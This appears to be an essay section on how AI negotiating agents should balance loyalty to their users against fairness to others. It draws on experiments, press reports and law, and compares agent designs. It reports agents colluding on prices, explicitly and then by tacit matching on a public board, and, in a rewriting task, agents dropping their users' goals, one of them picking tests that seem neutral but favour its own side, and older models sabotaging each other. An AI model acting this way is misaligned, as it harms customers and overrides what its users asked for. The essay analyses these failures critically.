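Telling agents to be considerate is unlikely to close the gap between stronger and weaker models. In the Project Swap book trades, which involved 201 employees, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half to try to get everyone, not just their own reader, a book they liked. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthlessness gained an agent's own reader 0.02, while running on Opus instead of Haiku gained 0.12. If the two effects add up, a cooperative Opus agent would still score about 0.10 higher than a ruthless Haiku agent. The scores come from rankings that Claude drew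 up for each reader, so they only roughly measure readers' satisfaction.

An agent would need still more information to correct for wealth. To charge a poor buyer less for the bicycle, the seller's agent has to find out that the buyer is poor. The book traders often got even their own readers' tastes wrong, and a stranger's finances are harder to judge. Richer buyers would also have a reason to pretend to be poor.

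Information about a buyer's means can also be used against them. The Business Times reports that American retailers use AI for "surveillance pricing", which predicts which customers will leave at a given price. A generous agent that knows a buyer is desperate can ask for less, but a selfish one can use the same knowledge to ask for more. A buyer might well prefer an agent that knows nothing about their circumstances to one that promises to use the knowledge kindly.

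Correcting for wealth deal by deal also helps only the people who happen to trade with someone richer. A market's rules can treat people more consistently. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Auctions give skilful hagglers less of an advantage than open bargaining does, but wealthy users can still outbid everyone else unless each agent starts with a similar budget.

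### People outside the deal

A deal can be fair to everyone who negotiated it and still harm people who didn't. In an experiment from August 2026, Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which competing sellers set prices for the same product. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Economic theory predicts that sellers in a single round will undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

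When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They kept colluding after every direct channel was removed, because they could still see each other's prices on a public board and match them to the penny.

Suppose 100 customers would each buy one item at the wholesale price of 10, but 20 of them would drop out if it cost 14. A price floor of 14 earns the sellers a profit of 320. The 80 remaining customers pay 4 more each, and the 20 who drop out lose another 40 if they valued the item at 12 on average, so customers lose 360 in total. An agent that includes everyone's gains and losses would calculate a net loss of 40, while one that is fair only to the other sellers would calculate a gain of 320 to share equally. Concern for the other negotiators would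 therefore make collusion more attractive.

Anthropic's agents were selfish, and they colluded too. So neither loyalty to the seller nor fairness between sellers protects the customers. The law protects them to some extent. An explicit agreement on a minimum price is illegal in most countries, but competitors who watch and match each other's prices without an agreement are usually within the law. An agent that obeys the law could therefore still keep prices high by reading the public board and matching its competitors' prices.

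Counting every effect on every outsider would go too far. Anyone who buys the last concert ticket disappoints the next person in the queue, and a shop that lowers its prices hurts its rivals. An agent that tried to weigh all such effects would be useless to its principal and would know far too little to weigh them well. It is more practical to rule out specific harms, such as defrauding outsiders or coordinating prices with competitors, even without communicating.

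Agents can make deals that leave out even their own users. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. Several groups running Claude Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest over which version performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. This was better than the outcome with some older models, which never moved beyond sabotage. But a loyal agent would normally ask its user before abandoning the task, however fair the contest seemed to the agents.

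### What companies and regulators had done by late 2026

The Financial Times reported on 18 October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*. In NDTV Profit's fuller English account, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes, and was exploring "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It was also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge whether another is reliable without becoming ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment, and the reports describe discussions, not company policy.

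One idea under discussion was a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. French law has governed this kind of arrangement since 1804, Clubic notes. Under article 1984 of the Civil Code and those that follow it, one person can authorize another to act in their name, but only within the limits of the mandate. But an AI agent isn't a person, and the Code was written for human representatives.

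A signed mandate could show the opponent that the agent has authority to close the deal, and give the user evidence if the agent exceeds that authority. It wouldn't guarantee that the agent will follow its instructions, and the user's price limit would have to stay private.

Existing law may already settle who is bound by an agent's deal. MIT Computational Law Report's *Agentic AI Systems* describes a research project on the hypothesis that American laws on electronic transactions can handle many of the problems that arise when an agent deals with third parties. Even if that is right, those laws mainly help to show that an agent's purchase binds its user, which can be true even when the deal is terrible for the user. Anthropic's remark that there is not yet a legal framework makes more sense as a comment on loyalty and fairness than on whether the contracts are valid.

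Project Swap's researchers compared AI agents with brokers, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A simple test would compare an agent's ranking of ten books with that of the reader it represents. An exam like this would check loyalty and competence but would not cover what the agent owes to the other side.

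Regulators had shown more interest in competition than in fair division. In July 2026, the French competition authority relayed several companies' concerns that agents might collude if they negotiated prices with each other, Clubic reports. The authority also called for open standards so that no dominant company could dictate the rules for trade between agents.

Common rules would still need someone to enforce them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone hurt by the combined behaviour of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. A customer who pays the sellers' inflated price has no contract with any of the agents that set it, and may not know they coordinated.

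### Three designs compared

A company could build a loyal agent with fixed limits on its conduct, a fair agent whose setting the user can change, or an agent with a fairness rule that nobody can switch off. The table shows what consumers and firms would get on average if they bargained with each other in the earlier 10-unit game. It assumes that fair agents give way when the other side insists. The first row gives a range because the result depends on whether two selfish agents fail to agree 50% or 20% of the time.

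| Design | Consumer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents on both sides | 2.5 to 4 | 2.5 to 4 |
| Fair default, which only firms change | 3 | 7 |
| Fixed fairness rule for both sides | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed fairness rule for consumers, while firms use another company's agent | 3 | 7 |

A loyal agent is the easiest of the three to explain to its user. It would bargain as hard as the user liked, within limits that could include honesty, obedience to the law, a ban on coordinating prices with competitors, and a duty to check with the user before giving up the main thing they asked for. But two such agents can waste much of the surplus, and the user with the better model will usually get more of what is left.

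A fair default suits people who don't want to bargain over every dollar, as long as the company tells them what the agent will concede. But people who bargain for a living are the most likely to change it. A consumer who negotiates a lease once every few years may never find the setting, while a landlord with 200 leases has much more reason to look for it. If every firm switched to a loyal agent and no consumer did, consumers could end up worse off than if both sides had loyal agents.

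A platform could fix this by telling the consumer's agent when a firm turns fairness off, so that the consumer's agent bargains selfishly too. The firm would then get between 2.5 and 4 by switching, instead of 7, so it would do better to keep the default and get 5. The platform would need to be able to verify both agents' settings, and the consumer would need to have agreed in advance that their agent may respond this way.

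A fixed fairness rule gives the best result in the table when it covers both sides, but one of the worst for consumers when firms can avoid it by switching to another developer. A single developer therefore can't do much with such a rule unless it runs both agents or a law also binds its rivals. The developer would also have to choose which split counts as fair and impose it on people who might have agreed on something else. That is hard to justify when one adult sells another a bicycle, but easier for rents or wages, where the parties rarely swap roles and many countries already limit what they can agree to.

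However a company designs its agent to split the gains from a deal, users must not be able to turn off the agent's protections for people outside the deal. If the ban on coordinating prices were only a default, for example, sellers who stood to gain from collusion could turn it off.
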